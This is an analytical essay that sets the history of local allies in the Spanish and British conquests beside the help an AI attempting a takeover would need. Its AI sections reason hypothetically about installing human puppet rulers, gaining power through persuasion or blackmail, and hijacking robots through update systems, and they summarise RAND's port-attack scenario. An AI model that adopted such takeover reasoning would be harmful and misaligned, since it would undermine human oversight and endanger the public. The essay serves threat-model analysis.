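Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 and executed him the next year. He then crowned one of Atahualpa's brothers, who died within months, and then another, Manco. Many Andean people accepted the Spaniards at first because Manco appeared to be in charge. The East India Company also governed in the name of a local ruler, the Mughal emperor. Its coins carried the emperor's name until 1835, long after he had lost nearly all his power.

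These rulers could also give their authority to the conquerors' opponents. Manco rebelled against the Spanish in 1536. In 1857 the rebel sepoys marched to Delhi and proclaimed the old emperor their leader.

AI can write a decree and imitate a president's voice well enough to fool many listeners, but the trick fails once the real president appears and denies it. Soldiers, judges and tax collectors mostly obey a person who holds an office. An AI that announced it had taken over would hold no office, so it would probably need someone who did, at least until it could use force on a large scale. It would need very few such people, and it could usually choose from several. When the Inca ruler Manco rebelled, the Spaniards crowned his half-brother Paullu.

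### Fighting

Manco's army of tens of thousands surrounded fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cuzco. The Spaniards had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies when the siege began, but more than 4,000 after two of Manco's brothers and other nobles of his faction joined them. Without these allies, the Spaniards would probably have lost the city.

AI can already do much of a staff officer's work, and some drones find their targets without a pilot once a crew has launched them. But an AI that lost its human crews would soon run out of weapons ready to fire. It could fight part of a battle, but it could not keep an army in the field, which Pizarro's allies did for him.

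### Carrying and feeding

Central Mexico had no draught animals or carts, so people had to carry everything an army used. When Cortés marched inland in August 1519, the Totonacs gave him about 200 porters to move his guns. Two years later, he needed thousands more to carry the timbers for his warships to the lake.

In India a shortage of food stopped an army that had just won a battle. Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, reached the capital of Mysore in May 1791, but his bullocks were dying and his men were hungry, so he destroyed his heavy guns and turned back. A few days later he met the army of his allies, the Marathas, who sold his soldiers food from their well-stocked camp market at high prices. Their commanders then asked him for a large loan, which he made with silver meant for the East India Company's trade with China. He returned the next year with grain from the Banjaras, a community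 of carriers who owned large herds of pack bullocks, and Mysore made peace.

An AI's computers need electricity and spare parts, and any people who fought for it would need food. Copies of the AI could order supplies and plan deliveries, but people would still have to do much of the driving, most of the loading and nearly all of the repairs.

### Building

Conquerors combined their own skills with other people's labour, as Cortés did to build the thirteen warships he used on the lake at Tenochtitlan. Martín López, a Spanish carpenter, directed the work. The Spaniards supplied ironwork, sails and rigging from the ships that had brought them to Mexico. Tlaxcaltecs cut the timber and helped shape it. By Cortés's account, more than 8,000 people from the province around Texcoco worked for fifty days on a canal to launch the ships into the lake. During the siege, his allies also filled the gaps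 that the defenders cut in the causeways, often the same gap several times.

An AI could replace López's knowledge by designing the ships, listing the parts and telling each worker what to do next. But replacing the 8,000 diggers would take machines that can work outdoors on a job nobody has set up for them.

### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025. Most are mechanical arms that repeat a few precise movements on production lines people have arranged around them. Factories average 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, and even South Korea, which has the most per employee, has about nine employees for each robot. Makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Of the jobs allies did for conquerors, robots have therefore gone furthest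 in taking over carrying, at least inside warehouses.

Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, would be more useful to an AI that wanted to replace people in buildings and vehicles made for people, but there are far fewer of them. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) puts the total for the year at more than 38,000 by the end of September, with most of the recent growth coming from parks, shops and other public places.

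Adding roughly 18,500 for 2025 gives about 57,000 in less than two years, slightly below Hassig's lowest figure for the indigenous warriors who besieged Tenochtitlan.

Most of these machines do not do the work of a porter or a builder. More than 60 per cent of those that Counterpoint Research counted went into entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Another 13 per cent went into manufacturing and 5 per cent into warehousing and logistics, about 4,000 robots together. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports a higher estimate from the research firm IDC, which found that close to 25,000 robots shipped in the first half of 2026 and that about 30 per cent of them, or some 7,500, went into real-world work. The estimates probably differ partly because the two firms count different things as work, since a robot that greets customers in a shop is doing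 a real job but could not repair a power line.

### What they do without a person in control

The best-documented humanoid robots at work repeat one task in one controlled area. Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in eleven months at a BMW plant, or about 270 a day. Agility says Digit moved about 25,000 crates at another company's sites with roughly 98 per cent accuracy. If the other 2 per cent went wrong, somebody had to deal with about 500 crates.

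People also help robots from a distance. In *Humanoid robot production surges*, Wang (2026) expects humanoids to stay mostly semi-autonomous in the near term, with a human operator steering them through certain tasks. A company that uses robot software from Physical Intelligence, a leading American developer, says each new version has made its robots faster and more reliable, but it still employs a "remote intervention team". An AI could presumably do that team's job if it were good enough at guiding robots.

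*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten general-purpose models on robot tasks. In the planning tasks, a model had to choose the right steps in a household or laboratory, such as heating an object and then putting it in the right place. In the manipulation tasks, it had to control a robot's arms and grippers. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3 per cent of the planning tasks but only 41.8 per cent of the manipulation tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best at manipulation, completing 47.8 per cent of the tasks.

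An AI that had to maintain its own data centres would often need to plug things in. Opus could pick up a cube and stack it on another, but in the same group of tasks it failed to put a peg in a hole or plug in a charger. The charger task required it to place the plug within 5 millimetres and about 11 degrees of the right position.

Long jobs were harder still. Each model tried ten sequences of five simple goals, and only 9 of the 100 attempts reached the end. Some models also did not detect their own failures. Two ordered a simulated body to sit on a couch, then reported that it was seated when it was not, and stopped. A robot that makes such mistakes needs someone to check its work, even if it never needs anyone to steer it.

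Software trained specifically to move robots does better on jobs it has practised. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LocoManiLab*, trained twelve such programs to control a humanoid in simulated homes and offices. People wearing virtual-reality headsets first showed the robot how to do each job. The best program overall succeeded 80.2 per cent of the time on jobs it had trained on, 25.2 per cent on new jobs in familiar rooms, and 8.2 per cent on new jobs in new rooms. No program did better than 15.5 per cent in new rooms. The size of the drop suggests that the programs had learned particular jobs more than general skills. They learned from about fifty hours of demonstrations at most, so a company with far more data might get better results.

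Other tests from the autumn of 2026 found the same weakness. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several well-known programs on tasks that need some common sense, such as picking up a partly hidden object, without training them on those tasks. No program succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on any task. *X2Real* (2026) found that robots often begin a long job correctly but fail at the last stages, where the movements must be precise. This is a problem for anyone hoping to do without human workers, because a partly connected cable is useless.

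Physical Intelligence says its π0.7 model handles new tasks, rooms and types of robot better than its earlier models. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) traced the failures of robots that move about and handle objects mainly to bad plans, bad positioning and clumsy handling. An AI agent that intervened at those points improved the results, including on a real two-armed robot. So copies of a general-purpose model may already make robots more useful by supervising them, even though the same models are poor at controlling robots directly.

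### Who teaches the robots

An AI can copy a skill between robots only after one of them has learned it, and at present robots learn best from people. Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of training data for a robot program made by Nvidia. Its success rate was 82.0 per cent when trained on human demonstrations alone, 58.2 per cent when trained on computer-made variations on a human demonstration, and 37.2 per cent when trained on movements generated by another AI. The amounts of data also differed, so the comparison is rough, but a second program showed a similar gap.

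Human teachers would therefore matter to an AI training robots to take over thousands of trades, but they would have little leverage, because the AI would need each lesson only once. The Spanish lost a Tlaxcaltec porter's labor when he went home, but robots would keep the skills they had already learned if a worker stopped giving demonstrations.

### Taking over other people's robots

An AI would not have to build its own robots if it could take control of those that people had bought for ordinary work. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND research paper, warns that an attacker, such as a hostile state or a misaligned AI, could be "one software update or hack away" from controlling them. The paper is most concerned about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It reports that robots of all kinds, including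 self-driving cars and drones, already outnumber the US government's civilian and military workforce. If many of them shared a software flaw, an attacker could use it to take over all of those robots at once.

Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the roads to keep fire engines out, and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of the nation's container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had already taken over much of the maintenance work, because fewer trained people would be left to do it.

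Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, shipped about three quarters of the humanoid robots that Counterpoint Research counted in the first half of 2026. This makes the warning more serious, because an AI that broke into both companies' update systems could reach most of the newest robots.

But a hijacked robot can do only what its body and software allow. Most of the 5 million industrial robots are bolted to the floor, and hijacking a humanoid that fails at three quarters of new jobs will not make it a good mechanic. Better software might get more out of the same machine, but it could not add a missing hand. Sabotage is also easier than useful work. An AI could do damage by crashing a delivery vehicle once, but to run a port it would need thousands of machines working every day, and people to charge and repair them. Hijacked robots could therefore replace some of the fighters an AI would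 need for a sudden attack, but they would be much less useful for holding what it had taken.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots that can do little beyond their intended job, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest that robots accept updates only by cable at authorised charging stations, and that some robots carry no computer powerful enough to run an AGI. Leaving out such a computer would help only if people could also block or cut the robot's wireless connection, because an AI could otherwise control it from a data centre. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every restriction has an economic cost, since the features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful.

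### Which work gave allies leverage

Malintzin was harder to replace than any single Tlaxcaltec warrior, but she had little leverage. She was an enslaved woman far from home, with nowhere better to go if she refused to translate. Manco had more leverage because he could raise an army, but he lost much of his value to the Spaniards once Paullu was willing to take his place. Individual porters and diggers were also easy to replace, and they usually worked because their own lords ordered them to.

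Allies gained the most leverage from fighting and supply. Both required thousands of people at once, more than the conquerors could bring across an ocean, and a few allied leaders could withdraw all of those people together. Tlaxcala's rulers could refuse Cortés 4,000 warriors without consequences. The Marathas could charge Cornwallis's hungry army whatever they liked for food.

AI at the end of 2026 is weakest at the physical work that allies did for conquerors. It can replace interpreters, clerks and most spies, but it would still depend on people for an army or a supply line. An AI that tried to conquer a country by force today would therefore need the kind of help that once gave allies their leverage.

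An AI that gained power by persuasion or blackmail would need much less of the help that allies gave conquerors. It would rely mainly on messages, secrets and a human ruler to speak for it, and AI can already do most of that work.

Not everyone whose work an AI needed would be in Tlaxcala's position. Lorry drivers work for thousands of separate firms, so an AI that hired them through ordinary companies could replace the few who refused. Soldiers and power grid staff could do more, because they belong to organisations that can stop work all at once. Robot makers such as AGIBOT and Unitree could also do more, by withholding new machines and spare parts, if they realised that the customer was an AI.

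## What local allies won from their conquerors

In 1520, when Cortés badly needed Tlaxcala's help, he promised it a share of whatever they conquered together, including several towns. In 1562, Tlaxcala's council told Philip II of Spain that it had still not received the towns. The Aztec empire had been gone for forty years by then, so the Spanish no longer needed Tlaxcala's help to defeat it. What allies received after the victory is evidence of whether a conqueror keeps its promises to people it needs less than before.

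### Tlaxcala's embassies

Tlaxcala sought its rewards mainly by sending nobles to Spain. *La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España* (Díaz Serrano, 2012) traces these journeys through the sixteenth century. Five nobles left with Cortés around 1527. One died, and the others returned in 1530 with little more than the empress's promise to ask what services they had performed.

Tlaxcala sent a second embassy in 1534. Spaniards had just founded Puebla less than 35 kilometres south of the city of Tlaxcala, and the nobles feared that the newcomers would interfere in their government, according to *Origen y significado del escudo de Tlaxcala* (Herrera Valdez, 2015). Emperor Charles V gave Tlaxcala the title of a loyal city and a coat of arms. He also pledged that neither he nor his successors would give the province away. This protected it from the *encomienda*, a grant that entitled a Spaniard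 to the tribute and labour of a native community. Tlaxcala's rulers would answer only to the king and his viceroy.

| Year | What Tlaxcala received | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1535 | City title, coat of arms, pledge never to give the province away | The Crown renewed the pledge in 1541 and kept the province under its own rule |
| 1545 | Rules for a council of native nobles | The Crown confirmed this form of government in 1563 and 1585 |
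| 1563 | The title "very noble and very loyal", eight family coats of arms, fixed borders | Spaniards went on acquiring land inside the borders |
| 1585 | Exemption of the whole population from tribute | Officials apparently never respected it |

The Crown was most reliable about promises that cost it little. It paid an artist three gold ducats to paint the 1535 grant, and a native council saved it the trouble of governing the province itself. A general exemption from tribute would have cost it 8,000 *fanegas* of maize a year (about 12,000 bushels). Tlaxcala asked for one in 1562, but Philip exempted only the families he gave coats of arms. The council called the 8,000 *fanegas* an injustice that year, but by 1567, when officials were about to reassess the tribute, it called them an ancient privilege and asked to pay no more. Philip finally granted the exemption in 1585, but his officials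 in Mexico seem to have ignored it, and in 1589 he had to order them to comply.

The council based its claim on a promise that Cortés had supposedly made in the king's name. Charles Gibson's *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952), the standard study, treats the council's statements of 1562 as important for its later campaigns. But the council had no written promise, and Tlaxcala was still asking for one in 1591. Díaz Serrano considers the appeal to Cortés's word an ingenious device. The story may still be true, because Cortés had good reason to promise a great deal in 1520.

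Fighting for Spain did not by itself secure good treatment. In the late 1520s, several Tlaxcalan priests and nobles died in the campaign to convert the province by force, including some who had fought beside the Spaniards a few years before. Later leaders presented Tlaxcala as the cradle of Christianity in America. Ocon argues that they kept self-government up to 1558 by adopting Catholicism, steadily appealing to Spanish officials and invoking the alliance.

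### Nobles and commoners

The council was made up of nobles, who gained more than the people they governed. Much of the petition of 1562 was about their own position. Royal officials had taken over collecting tribute ten years earlier, and a planned charge on each taxpayer would have given many lesser nobles the same standing as commoners. So the council asked the king to recognise them as *hidalgos*, members of the lower Spanish nobility, who paid no such taxes.

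Self-government protected Tlaxcala from Spanish masters, but commoners had reason to complain about their own rulers. In 1589 a group of nobles and commoners accused the council and the governor of collecting illegal taxes. A royal letter of that year describes native officials who sold the labour of more than 600 people a week outside the province. The workers received no pay and too little food, and many fell ill and died.

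Some noble families still benefited two centuries later. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen* describes José Salazar, a Tlaxcaltec noble who used the privileges of a *hidalgo* to become a master goldworker. The authorities made him swear never to take a non-Spanish apprentice.

### Allies who fared worse

Tlaxcala's neighbour Huejotzingo (also spelled Huejotzinco) had fought in many of the same campaigns. In 1560 its leaders wrote to Philip in Nahuatl to protest against a new tribute of 14,800 pesos a year, plus maize. They had been paying about 2,050 pesos. The Council of Huejotzingo's *Letter to the King of Spain* lists what the town had done for him. It had fed and clothed the Spaniards, carried their wounded, supplied wood and pitch for the warships used against Tenochtitlan, and sent its nobles to fight as far away as Guatemala. Cortés had often promised to speak to the king on the town's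 behalf, but the council wrote that "perhaps before you he forgot us."

The appeal failed. Huejotzingo said it was too poor to send anyone to Spain, whereas Tlaxcala's nobles lent their council 400 pesos for the embassy of 1562. That may explain some of the difference between them, but the embassy also failed to win Tlaxcala general relief from tribute. It won mostly honours, confirmation of the town's borders and government, and exemptions for a few families. Huejotzingo's troubles continued, and about twenty years later *Carta para D. Pedro Moya de Contreras, Arzobispo de México*, a letter on the town's behalf to the archbishop then governing the colony, condemned the forced labour of Indians for Spaniards as unjust and unchristian.

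The council of Huejotzingo also criticised Tlaxcala, saying that the Tlaxcaltecs had fought the Spaniards at first, had often run away in battle and had resisted the friars, while Huejotzingo had done none of these things. With each ally belittling the other's services, the king could play them off against each other, as the owner of a data centre could do with two power suppliers. A joint petition might have been harder to refuse, but the two towns were old rivals and each wanted to rank above the other.

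The worst betrayal happened while the Spaniards still needed native soldiers. In 1530 and 1531 Nuño de Guzmán, who had headed the royal court governing New Spain, took allies from Tlaxcala and Huejotzingo to conquer the north-west. His interpreter reported that at most about twenty of the 1,200 Tlaxcaltecs survived, nearly all of them in chains. Martínez Baracs (1993) quotes another witness, who remembered only two surviving nobles, chained together and guarding Guzmán's pigs. The soldiers could not easily desert so far from home, and their rulers could not withdraw them. Tlaxcala nonetheless listed the campaign among its services to the Crown in 1562.

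### The settlers of 1591

Tlaxcala had its best chance to bargain again when the Spaniards needed settlers for the northern frontier. In 1560 Viceroy Luis de Velasco asked for a thousand married men to settle at San Miguel, on the road to the silver mines of Zacatecas. The council agreed, then changed its mind, saying that Tlaxcaltecs had often gone to distant wars but never for good and never with their wives and children. Velasco insisted on volunteers, and when none came forward he sent people from another region.

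By 1590 Spain had been fighting the peoples of the north, whom it called Chichimecas, for forty years. Velasco's son, also called Luis and now viceroy himself, asked Tlaxcala for 400 families to live among them and help keep a new peace. The council drew up its conditions with the help of Franciscan friars, and in March 1591 the viceroy accepted most of them:

- The settlers and their descendants would pay no tribute and do no forced labour.
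- They would have land of their own, separate from Spaniards and from other Indians, with cattle kept at least three leagues away.
- They would have the status of *hidalgos*, and their leaders could carry arms and ride horses.
- Their markets would be free of tax for thirty years, and the Crown would feed them for the first two.

The people who stayed behind got very little. Tlaxcala had to send 65 or 70 workers a week to build Puebla's cathedral. It asked to stop sending them in return for losing 400 families, and Velasco reduced the weekly number by 25.

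The agreement nearly collapsed at the end of February, when the captains chosen to lead the settlers refused to go, probably with the support of one of Tlaxcala's highest lords. Velasco kept four of them in Mexico City and threatened them with a hundred lashes and exile if they kept opposing the plan. Others took their places, and in June about 345 married men set out with their families. The first settlers in one new town, San Andrés del Teúl, suffered a massacre the following April.

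During the negotiations, Velasco wanted to put Jesuits in charge of the settlers' churches. He gave way when the Tlaxcaltecs produced a royal decree that reserved their religious instruction to the Franciscans. He later told the king he did so partly to avoid changing a royal order and partly because the friars could otherwise have persuaded the settlers not to leave. His concession therefore does not show whether the decree or the risk of losing the settlers mattered more.

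Velasco's next actions suggest that it was leverage. In 1592, after the settlers had left, he imposed a new levy on Tlaxcala despite its privileges. Martínez Baracs thinks he meant to humble people who took too much pride in having been conquerors. The council resisted, and in 1599 the authorities jailed its members and seized the city's property. Velasco still wanted more settlers, but in 1593 he proposed to get them by deception. He suggested that the king ask Tlaxcala for more people without saying where they would go, and then put them to work near the mines.

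The settlers kept their privileges better than the province did. San Esteban, their town beside Saltillo, remained independent of the nearest Spanish magistrates until at least 1781. Barranco Muñoz (2023), in *La pérdida de privilegios administrativos tlaxcaltecas en el siglo XVIII*, dates the town's loss of administrative privileges to between 1786 and 1794. But the northern settlers kept serving as soldiers into the nineteenth century, so the Crown still had a reason to keep them content.

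Continued service did not always protect allies from tribute. Warriors from Tlaxcala and other parts of central Mexico helped to conquer Guatemala and its neighbours, then settled there. In 1539 the king freed these settlers from tribute, but local officials did not respect the order. The settlers went on fighting rebels and French raiders for the Crown, yet in 1573 they filled hundreds of pages with testimony to prove that they were conquerors and should not have to pay.

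### The Andean allies

In Peru, Pizarro's strongest supporters included peoples the Incas had conquered. *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira 2003) collects the early evidence for two of them, the Cañari and the Chachapoya of the northern Andes. Men from both peoples helped the Spaniards survive Manco's siege of Cuzco in 1536. Afterwards the Cañari who lived in the city served Spanish magistrates as guards and paid no tribute. The Cañari remained valuable to the Spaniards because Manco and his successors held out in the mountains until 1572, and the Cañari had reason to fear an Inca return.

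The Huanca of the Jauja valley, in the central highlands, were more important as suppliers. They kept accounts on *khipus*, knotted cords that recorded numbers and other information. In 1554 three of their representatives used them to list what one lord had given Pizarro and later royal captains. The Khipu Field Guide's *Khipu Recitation* reproduces the Spanish text of about 11,000 words. One early entry records 261 people who brought Pizarro loads of maize, potatoes and quinoa.

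The records also cover the civil wars among the Spaniards, when the Crown needed food and porters to defeat rebellious conquerors. This gave the Huanca a second claim on the king. Felipe Guacrapáucar, the son of another Huanca lord, travelled to Spain in the early 1560s and returned with a coat of arms. The Huanca seem to have won honours like this, but not repayment for most of what they had supplied.

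By then the lords and communities of the valley were spending heavily on lawsuits, often against one another. Together they spent about 60,000 pesos in the 1550s and 1560s, according to Medelius and de la Puente Luna (2004), in *Curacas, bienes y quipus en un documento toledano (Jauja, 1570)*. They sold llamas, cloth and coca to pay, and several people died on the hard journey to the court in Lima. In many of the lawsuits a chief lord was fighting the lords below him, who refused him goods and workers or wanted his position.

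In November 1570 Viceroy Francisco de Toledo ordered an inquiry into these costs and restricted the right to sue. He ordered officials to keep land titles and settlements that might prevent further disputes, and to burn the remaining court papers in the main square of the town of Concepción, in front of as many Indians as possible. Toledo could point to real waste and suffering, but his measures also took away one of the main ways native people could press claims.

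The lawsuits had already made local lords more dependent on the Spanish. In the 1530s Pizarro had depended on Huanca lords to provide food and porters for his army. By 1570 the chief lords could often control their subordinates only with Spanish support, and the Crown had the final say over who inherited a lordship. This left the lords much less free to withhold help.

### Why a distant king sometimes helped

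The king was useful to the allies because his interests differed somewhat from those of the Spaniards around them. Conquistadors wanted workers and tribute for themselves. The Crown also wanted tribute, but it had to keep the conquerors from becoming independent lords. Charles had made Cortés a marquis in 1529, with one of the richest estates in his empire, and had good reason not to let anyone else acquire Tlaxcala. The pledge of 1535 therefore served his own interests as well as Tlaxcala's.

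Spanish kings also claimed to rule as guarantors of justice, so a petition that reminded Philip of a royal promise could embarrass him. The council planned these appeals carefully. In 1552 it decided to send the king a painted history of Tlaxcala's part in the conquest, though the embassy never left. It also gave a friar gold to cover the cost of obtaining a royal decree. That August Philip, then still a prince, ordered the viceroy by decree to attend to Tlaxcala's complaints.

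The threat of revolt probably mattered as well, although Tlaxcala had no need to mention it. In the 1530s the Crown gave Moctezuma's son a post at court in Spain because its officials thought he would be dangerous at home. When a large rebellion broke out in north-western Mexico in 1541, Tlaxcala helped put it down. The Crown renewed Tlaxcala's privileges in 1541 and 1543, and officials could hardly have wanted Tlaxcala to join the rebels.

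But a king in Madrid had to rely on the people whose behaviour he was trying to correct. A viceroy could delay a decree or refuse nobles permission to sail to Spain, and the officials who collected tribute had little reason to collect less of it. So royal law worked best where it served the king's own interests, as with the ban on giving Tlaxcala away, and worked badly for the exemption of 1585, which cost the treasury money every year. Even a broken promise could be useful if it was written down, because the next generation could cite it. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* displays a manuscript from 1732–1808 that sets out the privileges Spanish monarchs had granted to the Tlaxcaltecs, who were still using their ancestors' service to Cortés to defend their rank.

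An AI that had taken control would have no king above it. People who felt cheated by one copy could complain to another, but if both had the same goals, this would be like appealing Velasco's decision to Velasco. They would need a separate power with its own reason to enforce the promise, such as a government that had kept its weapons or a rival AI. The promise would also have to be one the AI could keep without giving up much. In the example from Mohseni's model, people need a fifth of all resources to stay as well off as before, which is far more than it takes to grant a coat of arms.

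### Betrayed or rewarded?

Historians can find support for both descriptions of the allies, partly because their judgment depends on what they compare the allies' treatment with. Tlaxcala did better than Huejotzingo. It kept its own government, had royal protection from private Spanish masters, and in 1585 received the title of "distinguished" city, which gave it the same rank as Segovia and Valencia. Its leaders were skilled negotiators who won most of this after Tenochtitlan had fallen, so the story of simple betrayal cannot be right.

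The Tlaxcalans got much less than they said Cortés had promised. They did not receive the towns, and the general freedom from tribute came 65 years late and only on paper. Tlaxcala also lost the independence it had before 1519, when the Aztecs had blockaded it but never conquered it, and it now owed a foreign king maize every year. It might have lost its independence anyway, to the Aztecs or to a later Spanish expedition with other allies.

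The losses also fell unevenly. A noble family with a coat of arms could reasonably think the alliance had benefited them, but a commoner whom the council had hired out in Puebla, or a soldier who died in Guzmán's chains, gained little from being on the winning side.

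## Whether conquerors stopped needing local soldiers

In central Mexico, the Spaniards could do without an indigenous army within a few decades. The Tlaxcaltecs who settled on the northern frontier kept their privileges longer than those who stayed behind, probably because Spain still needed them as soldiers. The British depended on Indian soldiers until they left India.

### New Spain after 1521

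After the fall of Tenochtitlan, Spanish captains took indigenous armies with them to the next war and looked for more allies when they arrived. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala (Restall spells the name "Cakchiquel") joined Pedro de Alvarado in 1524 but later turned on the Spaniards and delayed the conquest for several years (Ovando, *From Allies to Adversaries*, 2024). In 1527 Pedro's brother Jorge set out for Guatemala with thousands of warriors from central Mexico, including some from Quauhquechollan, a town that had joined Cortés against the Aztecs. The few who survived recorded their journey and victory on a huge painted cloth, the subject of *Conquered Conquistadors* (UBC Press). Withdrawing their help did not enable the Kaqchikel to stop the Spaniards from bringing in other allies.

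Tlaxcaltec and Aztec veterans of these wars claimed that they had done most of the fighting, according to *Invading Guatemala* (Penn State University Press). They had reason to exaggerate because they wanted privileges, but they had also far outnumbered the Spaniards. *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew, 2012) follows one colony of these allies, Ciudad Vieja, through the whole colonial period. Its people were Nahuas (speakers of Nahuatl), Zapotecs and Mixtecs.

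The Spaniards still needed such armies in the 1540s. When the viceroy Antonio de Mendoza put down the north-western rebellion of 1541, he took a few hundred Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers. But epidemics were rapidly reducing the number of people who could fight on either side. Estimates of the indigenous population of central Mexico in 1519 range from about 5 million to 25 million. By the early seventeenth century, little more than a million remained. The Spanish population grew from a few hundred to tens of thousands over the same period, through migration and births.

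Tlaxcala lost leverage because Spain had fewer enemies to fight in central Mexico and Tlaxcala no longer had a rival power to join. But the Spaniards had not replaced the local people. In 1810, some 3.7 million of New Spain's roughly 6.1 million inhabitants were Indians, and about 1.1 million counted as Spaniards. Indians still grew much of the food and paid tribute long after the Spaniards had stopped needing tens of thousands of them as soldiers.

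Spain depended on local soldiers for longer where few Spaniards settled. Wikipedia's *Indian auxiliaries* notes that Spain kept using indigenous troops to hold its American colonies. In the Philippines, Spaniards took Manila in 1571 with help from the Visayan islands to the south, and later relied on soldiers from the nearby province of Pampanga. Few Spaniards wanted to live so far from Mexico, so Spain could not replace these soldiers with its own people.

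### How the sepoys bargained

India was more like the Philippines than central Mexico. On the eve of the 1857 mutiny, it had only about 43,000 European soldiers and about five times as many sepoys (David 2001, *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*). The East India Company divided the sepoys among three armies, based in Bengal, Madras and Bombay.

Sepoys used their numbers to bargain before 1857. In the winter of 1843–44, four Bengal regiments objected to serving without an extra allowance in Sind, a newly annexed province with a bad climate and high prices. The government disbanded one regiment and sentenced 38 men of another to punishments ranging from five years in prison to death. The other two regiments discharged 281 men. But in 1845 the governor-general, Henry Hardinge, raised monthly pay from eight and a half rupees to ten and a half for the sepoys stationed in Sind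 in place of those who had refused.

Hardinge wrote in 1844 that the sepoys saw collective bargaining, even when it led to mutiny, as a legitimate "means to obtain a justifiable end". Around the same time, a Madras cavalry regiment learned that its move to central India was permanent and brought no extra allowances. The men swore to stand by one another and returned to duty only after the government raised their pay.

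British victories also cost sepoys money. They earned more for serving outside British territory, so many in the Punjab lost allowances when Britain annexed it in 1849. Several regiments protested. Charles Napier, the commander-in-chief, restored more generous compensation for high food prices without consulting the government, and he left India after the quarrel that followed.

Despite these concessions, an ordinary sepoy's basic pay was seven rupees a month in 1857, the same as in 1800, although the price of grain had nearly doubled. The East India Company needed sepoys as much as ever, but they had fewer alternatives, which is one likely reason their pay did not rise. In the eighteenth century, an Indian soldier could leave the Company for a prince who was fighting it. By the 1850s, the Company had defeated or annexed most of the states that might have hired him.

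David thinks most of the active mutineers in 1857 mainly wanted to restore Indian rulers as their employers, because they expected this to improve their conditions of service.

### The mutiny of 1857

In early 1857 many Bengal sepoys believed that the cartridges for their new rifles contained cow and pig fat, which would have offended both Hindus and Muslims. Most historians have seen the mutiny mainly as a defence of religion and caste. David gives more weight to pay, poor promotion prospects and bad relations with British officers, and argues that conspirators used the cartridges as a pretext. The explanations are compatible, since a soldier angry about his pay may also fear for his religion. Both depend on the sepoys' ability to act together. Most of the Bengal infantry were high-caste Hindus, many from Oudh and neighbouring regions, so they had much more in common with one another than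 with their officers.

Three regiments at Meerut mutinied on 10 May and marched to Delhi. Within six weeks, nearly half the units of the regular Bengal Army had mutinied at least in part, or the British had disbanded them. British officers also disarmed many regiments before they could rebel. David's estimates show how much the outcome varied between different parts of the army:

| Troops | Mutinied | Disarmed or disbanded | Stayed loyal |
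|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Bengal infantry | 36,800 | 23,800 | 5,700 |
| Oudh Irregular Force | 8,900 | 300 | about 20 |
| Local battalions, mostly Sikh and Gurkha | 500 | 0 | 4,900 |
| Punjab Irregular Force | 3 | 0 | 12,700 |

Fewer than one in ten of the regular Bengal infantry stayed loyal. More may have been willing to serve, because nobody knows what the disarmed men would have done. In the Punjab Irregular Force, only three officers joined the mutiny. None of the Madras sepoys mutinied, and the Bombay army had only a few outbreaks.

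Bengal sepoys had helped Britain conquer the Punjab only eight years before they rebelled, so many Sikhs had little wish to help them. Sikh, Punjabi and Gurkha troops fought beside the British to retake Delhi in September. As in Mexico, old hostility between local peoples helped a foreign power find soldiers when it badly needed them.

Indian princes also had to guess who would win. Scindia, the ruler of Gwalior, maintained troops under British officers, and most of those troops mutinied in June. For four months they threatened and begged him to lead them against the British, but he kept them waiting until the British had enough soldiers to retake Delhi. A British agent at his court thought Scindia had stayed loyal because he expected the British to win. Scindia may also have been keeping his options open, since a letter attributed to him congratulates a rebel prince on driving the British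 out.

### A new ratio and a divided army

The British government took over India from the East India Company in 1858 and appointed a royal commission to reorganise the army. Jonathan Peel, the war secretary, led it, and nearly all its members were generals. In March 1859 the Peel Commission recommended keeping about 80,000 European soldiers in India, nearly twice as many as before the mutiny. It also recommended at most two Indian soldiers for each European in the Bengal cavalry and infantry, and at most three in Madras and Bombay. With 50,000 Europeans in Bengal and 15,000 in each of the other two armies, this allowed for 190,000 Indians, or about 2.4 for each European, down from five before the mutiny.

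The commission also wanted Europeans to control most of the artillery. The government then abolished all the regular Indian artillery, leaving Indians with only a few irregular units such as mountain batteries. It placed one European regiment beside every two Indian ones and kept European troops at every major station. Sepoys who mutinied would now face far more cannon than they had.

Officials disagreed more about recruitment. The commission proposed mixing different castes and nationalities within each regiment, so that no single group could dominate it. Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, wanted the regiments to differ from one another as well. He wrote in 1861 that if one regiment mutinied, he wanted the next to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it". In 1862 the government compromised. Some Bengal infantry regiments mixed their men throughout, while others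 put each group in its own company or recruited from only one group or district.

Commanders of the mixed regiments reported that years of serving together had worn away the differences between the men and given them a common loyalty to the regiment. The government feared that this would make it easier for them to mutiny together, and in 1883 it abolished full mixing in the Bengal Army. Recruiters had meanwhile turned from Oudh towards the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier. By 1893 only nine of the 64 Bengal infantry regiments were made up of high-caste men.

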